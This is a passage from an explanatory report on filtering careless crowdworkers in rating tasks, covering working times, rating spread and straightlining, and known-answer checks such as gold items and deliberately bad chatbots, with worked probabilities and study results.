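Filtering moved the coherence score most of the way to the teachers' score and the grammar score about a quarter of the way. The other two scores hardly changed. Coherence rose by 0.41 points, about twice the largest difference between the three days before filtering (0.19), so the rise probably exceeds the usual variation between groups of workers.

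However, workers agreed with each other least on this day, and a filter can improve bad data more. Higher scores for human-written stories also don't prove that the remaining workers could tell good stories from bad ones. These results are from 2021, on a platform that has since closed, so the 42% isn't a reliable estimate for raters today. Reconstructing working times still applies wherever raters can open several tasks at once.

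### Whether careless raters are faster

*Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which some participants were told to answer carelessly. A randomly chosen careless participant was faster than a randomly chosen careful one 87% of the time. The figure fell to 68% when people were careless only in the last third of the questionnaire. But the careless groups were also told to finish as quickly as possible, which made speed a better sign of carelessness than it would be among raters whose attention wanders or who do something else.

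In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, by contrast, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) found that workers who failed quality control were slower than those who passed. Crowdworkers chatted with several models and rated the conversations, and they failed if they did not rate a deliberately broken model clearly lower than the others. In one run, those who failed took 7.04 minutes per dialogue on average, compared with 6.53 for those who passed. In the other two runs, the differences were 0.71 and 0.10 minutes.

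The design of the dialogue task may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Workers had to send at least ten messages before rating, so even careless workers could not finish in seconds. They could still put little effort into the ratings, but rating took up little of the total time. Requesters running similar tasks would do better to time the rating page separately from the conversation. The average times could also combine workers who rushed with workers who left the page open, in which case a minimum time would catch only those who rushed.

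Even accurate times are hard to compare between groups. In the study by Karpinska and colleagues, teachers averaged 70 seconds per human-written story, while crowdworkers averaged 135 seconds on one day, after correction for overlapping tasks. Yet the teachers distinguished human-written from machine-written stories much more clearly. They could get used to the task over 200 stories of each kind, whereas most crowdworkers rated only one or two stories and were still learning the task.

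Difficult texts also take longer to rate. The teachers slowed to 87 seconds for machine-written stories of about the same length, because they kept trying to make sense of incoherent passages. A minimum time calculated from word count would be the same for both kinds of story. If a project mixes clear and confusing outputs, the requester should compare raters' times on the same items. Otherwise, a rater who happened to get the clear outputs will look careless.

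## Filters on the spread of ratings

A rater can write enough words, take enough time and still give every output the same score. Survey researchers call this straightlining when raters do it without regard to content. A spread filter, like the one Mertens and colleagues used, flags submissions whose scores vary too little.

### Measuring flat ratings

The usual measure of rating spread is the standard deviation of one rater's scores, which survey researchers call intra-individual response variability:

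spread = √( sum of (score − rater's mean)² ÷ (number of scores − 1) )

Goldammer, Annen and colleagues (2020), in *Careless responding in questionnaire measures*, give the example of someone who answers twenty items with ten 4s and ten 5s. Each score is half a point from the mean of 4.5, so the squared distances add up to 5 and the standard deviation is the square root of 5 ÷ 19, or 0.51.

The other common measure is the longest run of identical answers, also called the longstring. The two measures can disagree:

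| Twenty scores | Standard deviation | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 every time | 0 | 20 |
| 4, 5, 4, 5 and so on | 0.51 | 1 |
| Ten 4s, then ten 5s | 0.51 | 10 |
| Five 3s, ten 4s, five 5s | 0.73 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, repeated four times | 1.45 | 1 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags only the sequence of twenty 4s. A rater can pass by alternating between 4 and 5 without reading anything. Repeatedly counting up from 1 to 5 gives the highest spread in the table and the shortest possible run. *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous* (Denison and Wiernik, 2022) lists sequences like these among the patterns that careless people produce.

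The longest run depends on the order of the outputs, so a requester who shuffles them has to compute it from the order each rater saw.

Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by the number of scores, and some by dividing by one less. The difference hardly matters for twenty scores, but it does for five. The scores 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 have a standard deviation of 0.49 by the first formula and 0.55 by the second. Two popular Python libraries, NumPy and pandas, use different formulas by default, so the choice of library can determine whether this submission passes a 0.5 threshold.

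A requester can also check how often a rater gives their most common score. *KonIQ-10k* (2019), which presents a database of images with crowdsourced quality ratings, used this check to find what it called line clickers. It divided the number of times each worker gave their most common answer by the combined number for the other four answers. It removed the 121 workers, out of 2,302, whose ratio was above 2, meaning that one answer made up more than two-thirds of their ratings.

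This rule also catches people who vary their answers now and then. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, a 2025 survey study, distinguishes perfect straightlining, where every answer in a series is the same, from partial straightlining, where unusually many consecutive answers are the same. According to the study, perfect straightlining becomes rarer as a series gets longer, so partial straightlining may be the better sign of carelessness in long series.

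### Why careful raters can look flatter than random ones

Suppose a rater carefully reads five good answers from different models. The rater gives each one a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance of five equal scores is

0.1⁵ + 0.6⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.080, or 8%.

Someone who clicks at random on the five-point scale gives each score with probability 0.2. The chance of five equal scores is then

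5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

A filter that flags ratings with zero spread will therefore flag this careful rater about 50 times as often as the random one. In a pool of 900 careful submissions and 100 random ones, it would flag about 72 careful submissions and most likely no random ones.

A higher threshold flags more random clickers, but it flags far more careful raters too:

| Rule for five scores | Careful rater flagged | Random clicker flagged |
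|---|---|---|
| All scores equal | 8% | 0.16% |
| Standard deviation below 0.5, dividing by 4 | 36% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation below 0.5, dividing by 5 | 68% | 4% |

The last row holds because the standard deviation of five whole-number scores, calculated by dividing by 5, is below 0.5 whenever the scores are all the same or fall on two neighbouring points of the scale. A careful rater of good outputs usually gives scores like these, in some mix of 4s and 5s. The script for the invented rating task described earlier used this rule and would flag about two-thirds of such raters' submissions.

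The problem also occurs with higher thresholds and longer submissions. Over many outputs, this careful rater's standard deviation settles near 0.6 and the random clicker's near 1.4, so any minimum high enough to reject the random clicker would also reject the careful rater.

The filter does catch straightlining, since someone who always clicks the same score has a spread of exactly zero. Whether it is worth using depends on how many straightliners there are. Denison and Wiernik cite Johnson (2005), who found that 3.5% of participants in one dataset gave the same response throughout the survey. If 3.5% of submissions came from straightliners and the rest from careful raters like the one above, only 31% of the submissions with zero spread would be careless. Straightliners would have to make up more than about 7% of the pool for most zero-spread submissions to be careless.

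### More outputs, or more varied ones

The filter works much better when each rater scores more outputs. The table below uses the same careful rater and random clicker. Its last column gives the precision of a zero-spread filter if 3.5% of submissions come from straightliners and the rest from careful raters.

| Outputs scored | Careful rater gives equal scores | Random clicker gives equal scores | Precision |
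|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.16% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.00005% | 86% |
| 20 | 0.004% | almost never | 99.9% |

With twenty outputs, the filter flags nearly every straightliner and hardly anyone else. It still misses practically all random clickers.

Survey researchers also prefer to measure spread across many items. *ADHD Characteristics Are Linked to Divergent Risk-Taking Behaviors*, a 2026 survey study, pooled the items from its three questionnaires on the grounds that the standard deviation works best as a check across 25 to 150 items. A submission with five scores is far below that range.

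A requester whose tasks have only five outputs can pool a rater's submissions instead. The careful rater in the example would give five equal scores in each of three consecutive submissions only about 0.05% of the time, so a rater who does this is worth reviewing.

Pooling helps less when nearly all the outputs deserve the same score. Suppose a careful rater gives each output a 5 with probability 0.9. The rater will give five 5s in 59% of submissions, and twenty 5s in a row 12% of the time. Ratings may well be this uniform when a requester compares several strong models on easy questions.

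Including outputs of plainly different quality solves that problem. Suppose one of the five good answers is replaced by a bad one, which the careful rater gives a 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The careful rater's five scores can now be equal only if every answer gets a 3, which happens on average once in 100,000 submissions. The random clicker still gives equal scores 0.16% of the time. Some requesters deliberately include a degraded output to create this contrast.

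The contrast between good and bad answers protects careful raters, but it doesn't help the filter catch random ones. Adding an upper limit on spread wouldn't solve this. The ADHD study notes that high spread may be a sign of random answering, but careful raters can have high spread too. A careful rater who gives four good answers 4, 4, 5 and 4 and the bad one a 1 has a standard deviation of 1.52, which is also typical of random clicking.

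Speech tests have more built-in variety than most chatbot comparisons. In Naderi and Cutler's software, a session typically has 12 clips to rate, plus a clip of known quality and a trapping question. In their five-day reliability test, they analysed a filter only if enough submissions had failed it to give meaningful averages. The variance rule was not among the filters analysed, so it probably flagged few submissions. Raters who gave every clip the same score might also have failed another check.

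### Experiments on careless answering

Survey researchers disagree about whether spread and run length are worth computing. Goldammer and colleagues started the dispute with a 2018 experiment on 359 Swiss army conscripts. The conscripts used five-point scales to rate 94 statements, mostly about their platoon leader, their commitment to the organisation and their own conduct.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. They told 121 people to answer everything accurately. They told another 119 to pick any option on half of the statements, whether or not it applied to them. The remaining 119 had to give the opposite of their real answer on half of the statements, so that a 5 became a 1 and a 4 became a 2. Both of these groups answered the other half carefully, but the analysis counted them as careless.

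The researchers scored each measure by how often a randomly chosen careless participant would look more careless on it than a randomly chosen careful one. A useless measure would score 50%. The longest run scored 44% and spread only 35%. Spread scored below 50% because the careless participants' answers usually varied more than the careful ones'. A measure of whether people answered related statements consistently scored 94%.

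Denison and Wiernik replied that the instructions were unlikely to have produced uniform answers, so the experiment did not test measures designed to detect them. People told to give the opposite of their real answer have to read the statement and decide what they think, which is not careless in the usual sense. They would give the same answer throughout only if their real answers were all at the midpoint. People told to pick any option could repeat one, but they probably took the instruction as a request to answer randomly. That instruction also alternated with pages of careful answering, which does not resemble how people lose interest in a survey.

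This objection is convincing. The experiment shows that low spread is a poor sign of random answering, as we would expect from the five-output example. It provides little evidence about straightlining, which real respondents do engage in. In *More than just noise*, a 2026 survey by Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, students who failed an instructed item also had longer runs of identical answers (by 1.16 standard deviations).

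Denison and Wiernik suggested giving participants a goal, such as finishing as quickly as possible while still appearing careful, instead of telling them how to answer. The 2024 follow-up by Goldammer and colleagues used very similar instructions and compared 14 measures in five experiments.

In Studies 1 and 2, 698 conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for non-commissioned officer, then rated his personality on 60 items. This task is closer to rating model outputs than most surveys are, because everyone judged the same performance. The researchers told the careless groups to finish the survey as quickly as possible without being caught. In Study 3, the instructions did not work as intended, so the researchers did not analyse detection. In Studies 4 and 5, workers on Prolific rated their own personality twice, first carefully and then, in the careless groups,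 without effort. The researchers assured them they would be paid in any case.

The table shows how often each measure correctly ranked a careless participant against a careful set of answers. The 2024 figures are for people who were careless throughout. "Agreement with others" is the correlation between one person's answers and the sample's average answers.

| Experiment | Longest run | Rating spread | Time per item | Agreement with others |
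|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Study 1 | 44% | 35% | 62% | not tested |
| 2024, Study 1 (speaker, items worded both ways) | 64% | 62% | 87% | 85% |
| 2024, Study 2 (speaker, items worded one way) | near chance | near chance | 85% | 86% |
| 2024, Study 4 (own personality) | 70% | 60% | 91% | 94% |
| 2024, Study 5 (own personality) | 69% | 66% | 92% | 91% |

When people were careless only in the last third of the questionnaire, spread never identified them better than chance, and in Study 2 it was again more likely to flag careful people than careless ones. The longest run did slightly better than chance in Studies 4 and 5 (58% and 59%). The researchers recommend against using either measure.

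The difference between Studies 1 and 2 fits the earlier calculation. In Study 1, half of the items for each trait described its opposite, so a careful rater who found the speaker outgoing had to agree with some items and disagree with others. In Study 2, all the items for a trait pointed the same way, so a careful rater could give similar answers to many in a row. Opposite wording makes careful raters vary their answers, as a plainly bad output does in a rating task.

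It is unclear whether the new instructions produced uniform answers. Goldammer and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions in Studies 1 and 2 gave people a reason to straightline, since it is fast, but also a reason not to, since it is easy to spot. They also showed each item on a separate page, so nobody could click down a column of identical answers.

Participants in Studies 4 and 5 faced no penalty, and some of them probably straightlined. In both studies, the researchers could not calculate the agreement measure for some people in the fully careless group, most likely because a correlation is undefined when a person's answers are all the same. The longest-run measure also did best in these two studies, but their participants and questions differed from those in the earlier ones.

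Even then, the percentages are a poor guide to how well a zero-spread filter works, because they combine straightliners and random clickers. Suppose 30% of careless participants straightline and 70% click at random. Every straightliner has a lower spread than every careful participant whose answers vary at all. If the random clickers have a lower spread than careful participants only 35% of the time, as the careless groups did in 2020, the measure as a whole is right 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 35% = 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But a filter that flagged only zero spread over 60 varied items would catch all the straightliners, 30% of the careless group, and hardly any careful participants.

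The researchers also combined spread, longest run and time per item into one score. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of careful answers, the score caught 63% of fully careless participants in Study 1, 75% in Study 4 and 83% in Study 5. Time may account for most of this performance, since time alone did far better than the other two measures. The researchers chose the weights using the same participants, so a requester applying them to new raters should expect somewhat lower detection rates.

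Researchers in this field often recommend combining several measures because, according to *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* (2026), each measure is sensitive to only one type of careless behaviour. Run length and spread detect answers that are too consistent, while other measures detect those that are too inconsistent.

But false positives add up when several measures are combined. In the 2020 experiment, Goldammer and colleagues flagged anyone who failed at least one of five other measures, each with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of careful participants. Together, the measures caught 96% of the careless participants but also flagged 21% of the careful ones. With stricter thresholds that each wrongly flagged 1%, they caught 75% of the careless participants and flagged 4% of the careful ones.

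Many of the better measures don't carry over to rating tasks. Checking for consistent answers requires several statements about the same thing, but raters usually score each output once. Checking agreement with other raters does carry over if several people rate the same outputs. *KonIQ-10k* also removed 68 workers whose ratings had a correlation below 0.5 with the preliminary averages. Checking agreement can detect random clicking, which spread filters miss, but it can also penalise a careful rater with unusual views.

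### When a constant answer is sincere

Denison and Wiernik recommend asking which answers a conscientious person could not possibly give. Such a person is unlikely to give the same answer to every item about positive feelings, but it is possible. Giving the same answer throughout a personality questionnaire with opposing statements makes no sense, because the person would be agreeing that they are both outgoing and reserved.

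*From Willingness to Practice*, a 2026 survey of primary school teachers, applied this kind of test. Of 341 respondents, 29 gave the same answer to all 42 items, and 27 of them chose the midpoint every time. Some items were favorable to teaching critical thinking, while others described it as not expected of teachers or cited a lack of time and resources. The researchers excluded the 29 because they thought nobody could sincerely give the same answer to all the items. A teacher with no opinions might choose the midpoint throughout, but carelessness seems more likely. The researchers also repeated their analysis with a stricter rule that excluded 46 people whose longest run of identical answers covered at least half the items.

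In rating tasks, whether identical responses indicate careless work depends on what the correct answers are. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, used Mechanical Turk workers for two jobs and excluded those who always chose the same answer within a task. The answers they studied were written by people, but a requester might apply the same rule to ratings of model outputs.

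In one job, workers saw ten usernames at a time and classified each as male, female or neither. About 80% of the names were male. If the names were assigned to tasks at random, all ten would be male in about 11% of tasks (0.8¹⁰), or roughly five of the 44. A worker who classified every name correctly in one of those tasks would have been excluded for giving the same answer ten times.

In the other job, workers chose the better of two answers to each of ten programming questions. If the better answer was equally likely to come first or second, a worker who always chose correctly would pick the same position ten times in 0.2% of tasks. The rule was therefore about 50 times more likely to exclude a perfect worker in the first job than in the second. Requesters can estimate this risk before collecting ratings if they know roughly how often each answer is correct.

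Even a balanced design leaves some doubt when a person makes only a few comparisons. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes two people who each compared six pairs in a dataset on reading level and always clicked the left-hand item. One agreed with the overall ranking on five pairs, and the paper's method classed this person as normal. The other agreed on three, and the method classed them as abnormal. A rule based only on the share of left clicks would have treated them alike.

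Looking at accuracy as well as position is sensible, but six pairs are too few to be confident about either person. If the better item is equally likely to be on either side, a careful rater and someone tossing a coin will each choose the same side all six times about 3% of the time. Someone who always clicks left without looking will agree with the ranking on at least five of six pairs 11% of the time, so the person classed as normal may have been lucky.

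Safety ratings raise the problem in another form, because raters may sincerely find most outputs harmless. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts for the DIVE dataset. Each rater, hired through Prolific, judged about 50 prompt-image pairs on a five-point scale from "Not at all harmful" to "Completely harmful". As attention checks, raters also saw five plainly harmless pairs, such as a photo of a dog for a prompt asking for one.

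The correct answer to all five attention checks was "Not at all harmful", so someone who clicked it every time would get a perfect score on them. The researchers therefore flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, to detect partial straightlining on that answer. Including some plainly harmful images among the checks would have addressed this weakness more directly, but it would also have shown raters more disturbing material.

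A careful rater could easily reach the limit. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each pair, and at most one of the five had marked the pair unsafe in 594 of the 1,000 cases. Someone who found only those pairs harmless would choose "not harmful" about 30 times in 50, and the five attention checks would bring the total to 35, which is the limit. Someone who followed the majority of the policy raters would reach about 43. The five-point scale makes high counts somewhat less likely, since a rater with slight concerns can choose a point above the lowest.

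Rastogi and colleagues used the flag only to select raters for manual review. Reviewers looked at whether mistakes on the attention checks were understandable, whether the rater always gave matching answers to the two questions about harm (to the rater and to others), and whether the stated types of harm made sense. They also read the rater's comments, and substantive comments could save a submission. For raters with a short total time, they checked whether individual items had taken less than 10 to 15 seconds. After this review, they decided whether to keep or discard each rater's data.

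The team recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 demographic groups, or 690 to 750 in total, and its main analysis includes 637. The checks together seem to have removed between 8% and 15% of raters. That range does not show how many of the raters who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times were careless.

Automatic exclusion would have been especially damaging here because the dataset was meant to show how perceptions of harm differ between groups. When judging harm to themselves, women tended to give higher scores than men, and Black raters higher scores than White raters. A fixed limit on "not harmful" choices would probably exclude more men than women and more White raters than Black raters, even if all were equally careful. It would also raise the average harm score, because it would remove only raters who saw little harm in the images.

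## Checks with known answers

A submission can have a normal length, working time and rating spread even if its scores have nothing to do with the outputs. A known-answer check tests whether the scores depend on the outputs. The requester mixes in an item whose correct rating they already know, or two items whose correct order they know, and checks whether the rater's scores match. These items take paid time without producing new ratings, so requesters tend to include only a few.

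### What each kind of check misses

An instructed item states which answer the rater should give. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, raters answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment, and a few items specified both answers. Someone answering at random would get one of these items right 25% of the time and all three out of three right 1.6% of the time. The study required at least 80% correct and excluded a rater who got two out of three. That rule is harsh for so few items, because a careful rater who slips on one in 20 would miss at least one of three 14% of the time.

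Instructed items show whether raters read the text but not whether they judge it well. Another rater in the same study passed them but was also dropped, because their average kappa with the other raters was only 0.13 on one of the two questions. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated responses from AI assistants in a study that included attention checks, but each rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

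A gold item looks like any other output, but the requester already knows the right rating. The harmless images in the DIVE study are an example. If all the gold items are known to be good, a rater can pass by scoring everything high. In the experience of Ji and colleagues, many crowdworkers try this. Adding gold items known to be bad catches these raters.

A rater can also easily pass a single gold item by luck. Amendola and colleagues put one attention check in each ten-question task. If that check offered two options, someone guessing would pass half the time.

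In an exact-repeat check, the rater sees the same output twice, with other outputs in between, to test whether the scores match. This check will pass someone who gives every output a 4, and it may fail a careful rater who scores the repeat differently after seeing better or worse outputs.

A degraded output is one the requester has deliberately damaged, for example by swapping words at random. It should score lower than an undamaged output, so raters who give everything the same score fail this check. But raters can pass by spotting the damage, even if they can't tell a good output from a slightly better one.

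| | Gives everything the top score | Scores at random | Reads carefully but judges poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed item | Fails, unless told to choose the top score | Usually fails | Passes |
| Gold item known to be good | Passes | Sometimes passes | Usually passes |
| Gold item known to be bad | Fails | Sometimes passes | Usually passes |
| Exact repeat | Passes | Usually fails | Usually passes |
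| Degraded output and its original | Fails | Passes up to half the time | Usually passes |

Using several items makes it harder to pass by luck. On a five-point scale, someone scoring at random rates the original above its damaged copy 40% of the time, but does so for all of five pairs only 1% of the time. However, a careful rater who gets each pair right 95% of the time gets all five right only 77% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the careful rater's chance of passing to 98% and the random scorer's to 9%.

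### A deliberately bad chatbot

Ji and colleagues built a check of this kind into their study of chatbots on Mechanical Turk. It works as follows:

1. The rater opens a task with six chatbots in random order. Five are ordinary and one is deliberately bad, but the rater doesn't know which.
2. The rater sends at least ten messages to a chatbot. They then use a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agree with seven statements, for example that the chatbot was interesting, fluent or repetitive. They do the same for the other five.
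3. The bad chatbot ignores what the rater writes. It takes a random reply from a collection of old conversations and replaces some of the words with words from another conversation. An eight-word reply loses three of its own words. One result was "I like but ishuold go, books".
4. A significance test compares the rater's scores for the bad chatbot with the same rater's scores for the ordinary ones. It gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the rater scored both kinds alike.
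5. If p is 0.05 or more, the researchers drop the rater's data.

The test compares each rater's scores only with that rater's other scores, so it does not penalise unusual opinions or generally harsh scoring. Researchers also don't need to write good conversations in advance, and a bad chatbot is easy to make.

The significance test may pass some careless raters well over 5% of the time. A rater's seven scores for one conversation are not independent, because someone who dislikes a chatbot will mark it down on most statements. If a careless rater forms a random overall opinion of each chatbot and scores all seven statements to match, the bad chatbot will come last one time in six, and a test that treats the scores as independent could easily find the gap significant.

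The check can also fail careful raters who dislike all the chatbots. The weakest ordinary models in this study averaged only about 29 out of 100, even among raters who passed, so someone who got several of them had little reason to rate the bad one much lower. Today's chatbots are far better, so the bad one should now be easier to tell apart.

In the first run, 173 of 249 raters passed (69.5%). When the researchers repeated the study with the same task and check, 139 of 248 passed (56.0%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002), so the second group of raters was probably worse. In a third run, where the researchers set the topic of conversation, 69.0% passed.

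Raters who failed wrote only slightly shorter messages to a chatbot than those who passed, with a median of 22 characters compared with 27. A length check would probably have separated the two groups poorly.

Ji and colleagues also compared pairs of raters who had done the same task. Among raters who passed the check, the correlation between two raters' scores was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Among those who failed, correlations were spread almost evenly over nearly the whole possible range, as they would be if people scored at random. This is good evidence that the check mostly caught careless raters. But the correlations among raters who passed may overstate how well they agreed about the ordinary chatbots. If the correlations include scores for the bad chatbot, these raters will agree partly because they all had to mark it down to pass.

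In the study's main result, the average scores of ten chatbots correlated at 0.969 between the first two runs. The ten chatbots were five models, each tested with and without an invented personality. The correlation was lower for some individual statements, down to 0.646 for the one about how robotic the chatbot seemed.

We cannot tell how much the filter contributed to the 0.969 correlation, because Ji and colleagues do not report the same correlation for all raters, including those who failed. Their appendix reports a correlation of 0.959 between runs for "raw" scores, but "raw" there means only that they had not adjusted the scores for how harshly each person rated. The first run's table includes 7,525 ratings, exactly the number from raters who passed.

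The correlation might have been nearly as high without the filter, because random ratings pull all the chatbots' averages towards the middle but hardly change their order. Suppose the raters who failed scored entirely at random, and that scores for single conversations typically lie 0.6 standard deviations from the chatbot's average. Including the failed raters would then lower the expected correlation between runs only from about 0.95 to 0.93.

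Payment did not depend on the filter, so raters could receive the $0.99 fee even if the researchers dropped their data, though the instructions warned that obvious attempts to game the task would lead to rejection. Six conversations at the reported average of nearly seven minutes each take about 40 minutes, so the fee was roughly $1.50 an hour. Such low pay may have contributed to the failures.

### From 200 raters to eight

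Requesters can also use known-answer checks to choose raters before the main task. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could reliably evaluate summaries of news articles. They admitted only those in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The first stage was a qualification task. After training, workers read three documents with one summary each and answered six yes-or-no questions about every summary, such as whether it was grammatical and whether everything in it came from the document. The researchers compared the answers with their own. They also included an instructed item, in which they told workers to ignore the task and select particular answers. Workers qualified if they followed this instruction and made at most one mistake on the summaries.

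Workers who qualified could take an endurance task, in which they rated 40 summaries in ten batches for how well each captured the important information. The final task had 30 batches of four summaries, which workers compared with a reference summary.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed the instructed item | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
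| Accepted the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished all ten batches | 12 |
| Finished the final task within a week | 8 |

The team counts 12 good raters out of 200, or 6%, at a cost of about $43 each. But the last 18 workers to drop out declined a task or didn't finish it, rather than failing a check. The share of workers who met the quality criteria was 13%.

The 13% figure probably understates how many workers were careful. The test required 18 judgments, six for each of three summaries, so a worker who agreed with the researchers on 90% of judgments would have only a 45% chance of making at most one mistake. Someone guessing would almost never qualify. The rule therefore keeps out guessers but also rejects many competent workers, which is reasonable if the requester needs only a few raters and can keep looking.

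The instructed item seems to have identified careless workers. Excluding those who failed the item raised average agreement across the four rounds of the qualification task from 0.25 to 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. In the final task, agreement was 0.53 among the eight remaining workers, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection.

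Agreement among the selected workers does not show that they were right. On the endurance task, their agreement was 0.40, compared with 0.20 among three researchers. But on 50 questions from the final task, their typical scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with expert judgments. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' judgments.

*Needle in a Haystack* draws no conclusion from the workers' correlation because the reported 95% interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65. About ten questions would give an interval that wide. With 50 independent questions, it would run from about −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out a strong correlation. Several questions concerned the same articles, so they were not fully independent, and the true uncertainty probably lies between these two estimates.

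Workers who pass a check at the start may still be careless later. One of the 12 workers who finished the endurance task agreed much less with the others and submitted most batches in less time than the researchers thought necessary to read the article. The short times are weak evidence of carelessness because the researchers assumed a reading speed of only 130 words a minute, about half that of a typical adult. The low agreement is stronger evidence, and removing this worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

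### Pass rates in 2025

Two studies from 2025 found much lower pass rates than Ji and colleagues did. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) asked Mechanical Turk workers to score German-to-English translations. Workers either read each translation or listened to a computer voice reading it, and compared it with a reference translation. About 20 of the 100 translations in a task were controls, either exact repeats or copies with randomly substituted words.

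For each rater, the researchers measured how far the score fell when a translation was damaged and how far it moved when the same translation came up again. Raters passed if a significance test showed that damage changed their scores more than repetition did. This catches both people who score everything alike and people who score at random. Only 42 of 225 raters (19%) passed in the text version and 48 of 242 (20%) in the audio version. The team approved the work of 47 raters in the text version and 52 in the audio version, and refused to pay for the rejected work.

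The raters who passed still ranked a human translation last of ten in both versions, behind nine machine translations. Haq and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations and mark down a human one that departs from the reference. Raters can spot randomly substituted words without being able to recognise a good translation in unfamiliar wording.

When Haq and colleagues repeated the audio version, the systems' scores correlated only weakly with those from the first run. Their filter was far stricter than the chatbot study's, yet their results were much less repeatable. This is probably because the machine translations were all of similar quality, and small differences are hard to reproduce even with careful raters. In the text version, the translation systems' average scores spanned 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.78 for the ten chatbots.

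*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied one-sentence hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer descriptions. The researchers asked 124 native English speakers on Prolific to mark any words that the description did not support. Each person checked eight advertisements and two gold items with obvious errors. One gold item advertised a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the raters passed both gold items, although the researchers had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing.

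Many raters marked passages that had no errors. Experts at the travel company trivago reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly more than half. Raters made this mistake more often with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that raters who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported.

Two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed the same gold items, so a requester cannot use such items to tell whether a person or a model did the rating. Passing can also be weak evidence of accurate rating, since o3-mini missed most of the errors that people marked in the other advertisements. Some of those marks were wrong, but probably too few to explain all the misses.

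People who use chatbots may still fail questions that a chatbot would get right. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy. They classed 46 of the 199 participants as likely chatbot users, mainly because of how those participants copied and pasted text. Three leading chatbots all answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, but only 67% of the likely chatbot users did, compared with 91% of the other participants.

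Xu and Malkin suggest that people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. The platform could also explain the gap, because 41 of the 46 likely chatbot users were on Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the other 153 participants. Either way, the question would not have detected chatbot use well, since it flagged about 15 likely users and 14 other people.

### Bad raters, hard tasks or bad checks

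| Study | Check | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, two identical runs | Bad chatbot scored below ordinary ones | 69.5% and 56.0% |
| *A Needle in a Haystack* | Instructed item | 69% |
| *A Needle in a Haystack* | Instructed item and at most one mistake on three summaries | 13% |
| Haq and colleagues, text and audio | Repeats and damaged translations | 19% and 20% |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Two gold items with obvious errors | 24% |

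A low pass rate can mean that most raters were careless or that the check rejected careful ones. Comparing the scores of raters who failed with other raters' scores helps distinguish the two. If the scores are unrelated, as in the chatbot study, the check is probably catching carelessness. If those who failed agree with other raters about as well as those who passed do, the check is mostly discarding good work. Neither of the two 2025 studies reports this comparison.

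Schmidtová and colleagues provide evidence that the task matters. They also used older data in which raters only had to say whether a hotel advertisement contained an invented claim, a contradiction, both or neither. That task had one gold item with a prominent error, and filtering out everyone who failed it left 19 to 22 of the 30 judgments for each advertisement, so about two-thirds of raters passed. If they had the same, independent chance of passing a second item, about 46% of all raters would pass both.

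Only 24% passed in the marking task, about half that rate. The raters were different people, which may explain some of the gap, but finding and marking the exact words is also harder than choosing one of four labels and gives raters more ways to fail. The paper does not say whether someone who noticed the Hudson River but marked too few words, or chose the wrong type of error, would have passed.

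Significance tests can fail careful raters when there are too few control items. Suppose a translation task has ten repeats and ten damaged copies. Damage lowers a careful rater's score by 15 points on average, and the changes in score have a standard deviation of 15 points. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level would miss the difference about half the time. If Haq and colleagues' test failed careful raters at a similar rate, a pass rate of 20% could mean that around 40% of the raters were careful.

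People who pass an easy attention check can still make many rating errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a study in which people judged whether language models' answers were correct, all 19 participants who finished passed the attention check, but their judgments were right only 81% to 84% of the time. With so few participants, the perfect pass rate is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

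Better recruitment seems to reduce the share of ratings that fail these checks. Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, had 275 professionals and freelancers score translations into 13 languages. Everyone had first passed a reading test in the source language. Each batch of 44 translations included a good one, a bad one and a repeat of each. The team discarded 14.6% of the ratings because the rater did not score good translations significantly differently from bad ones. They compare this with up to 60% in crowdsourced evaluations for WMT, an annual machine-translation conference.

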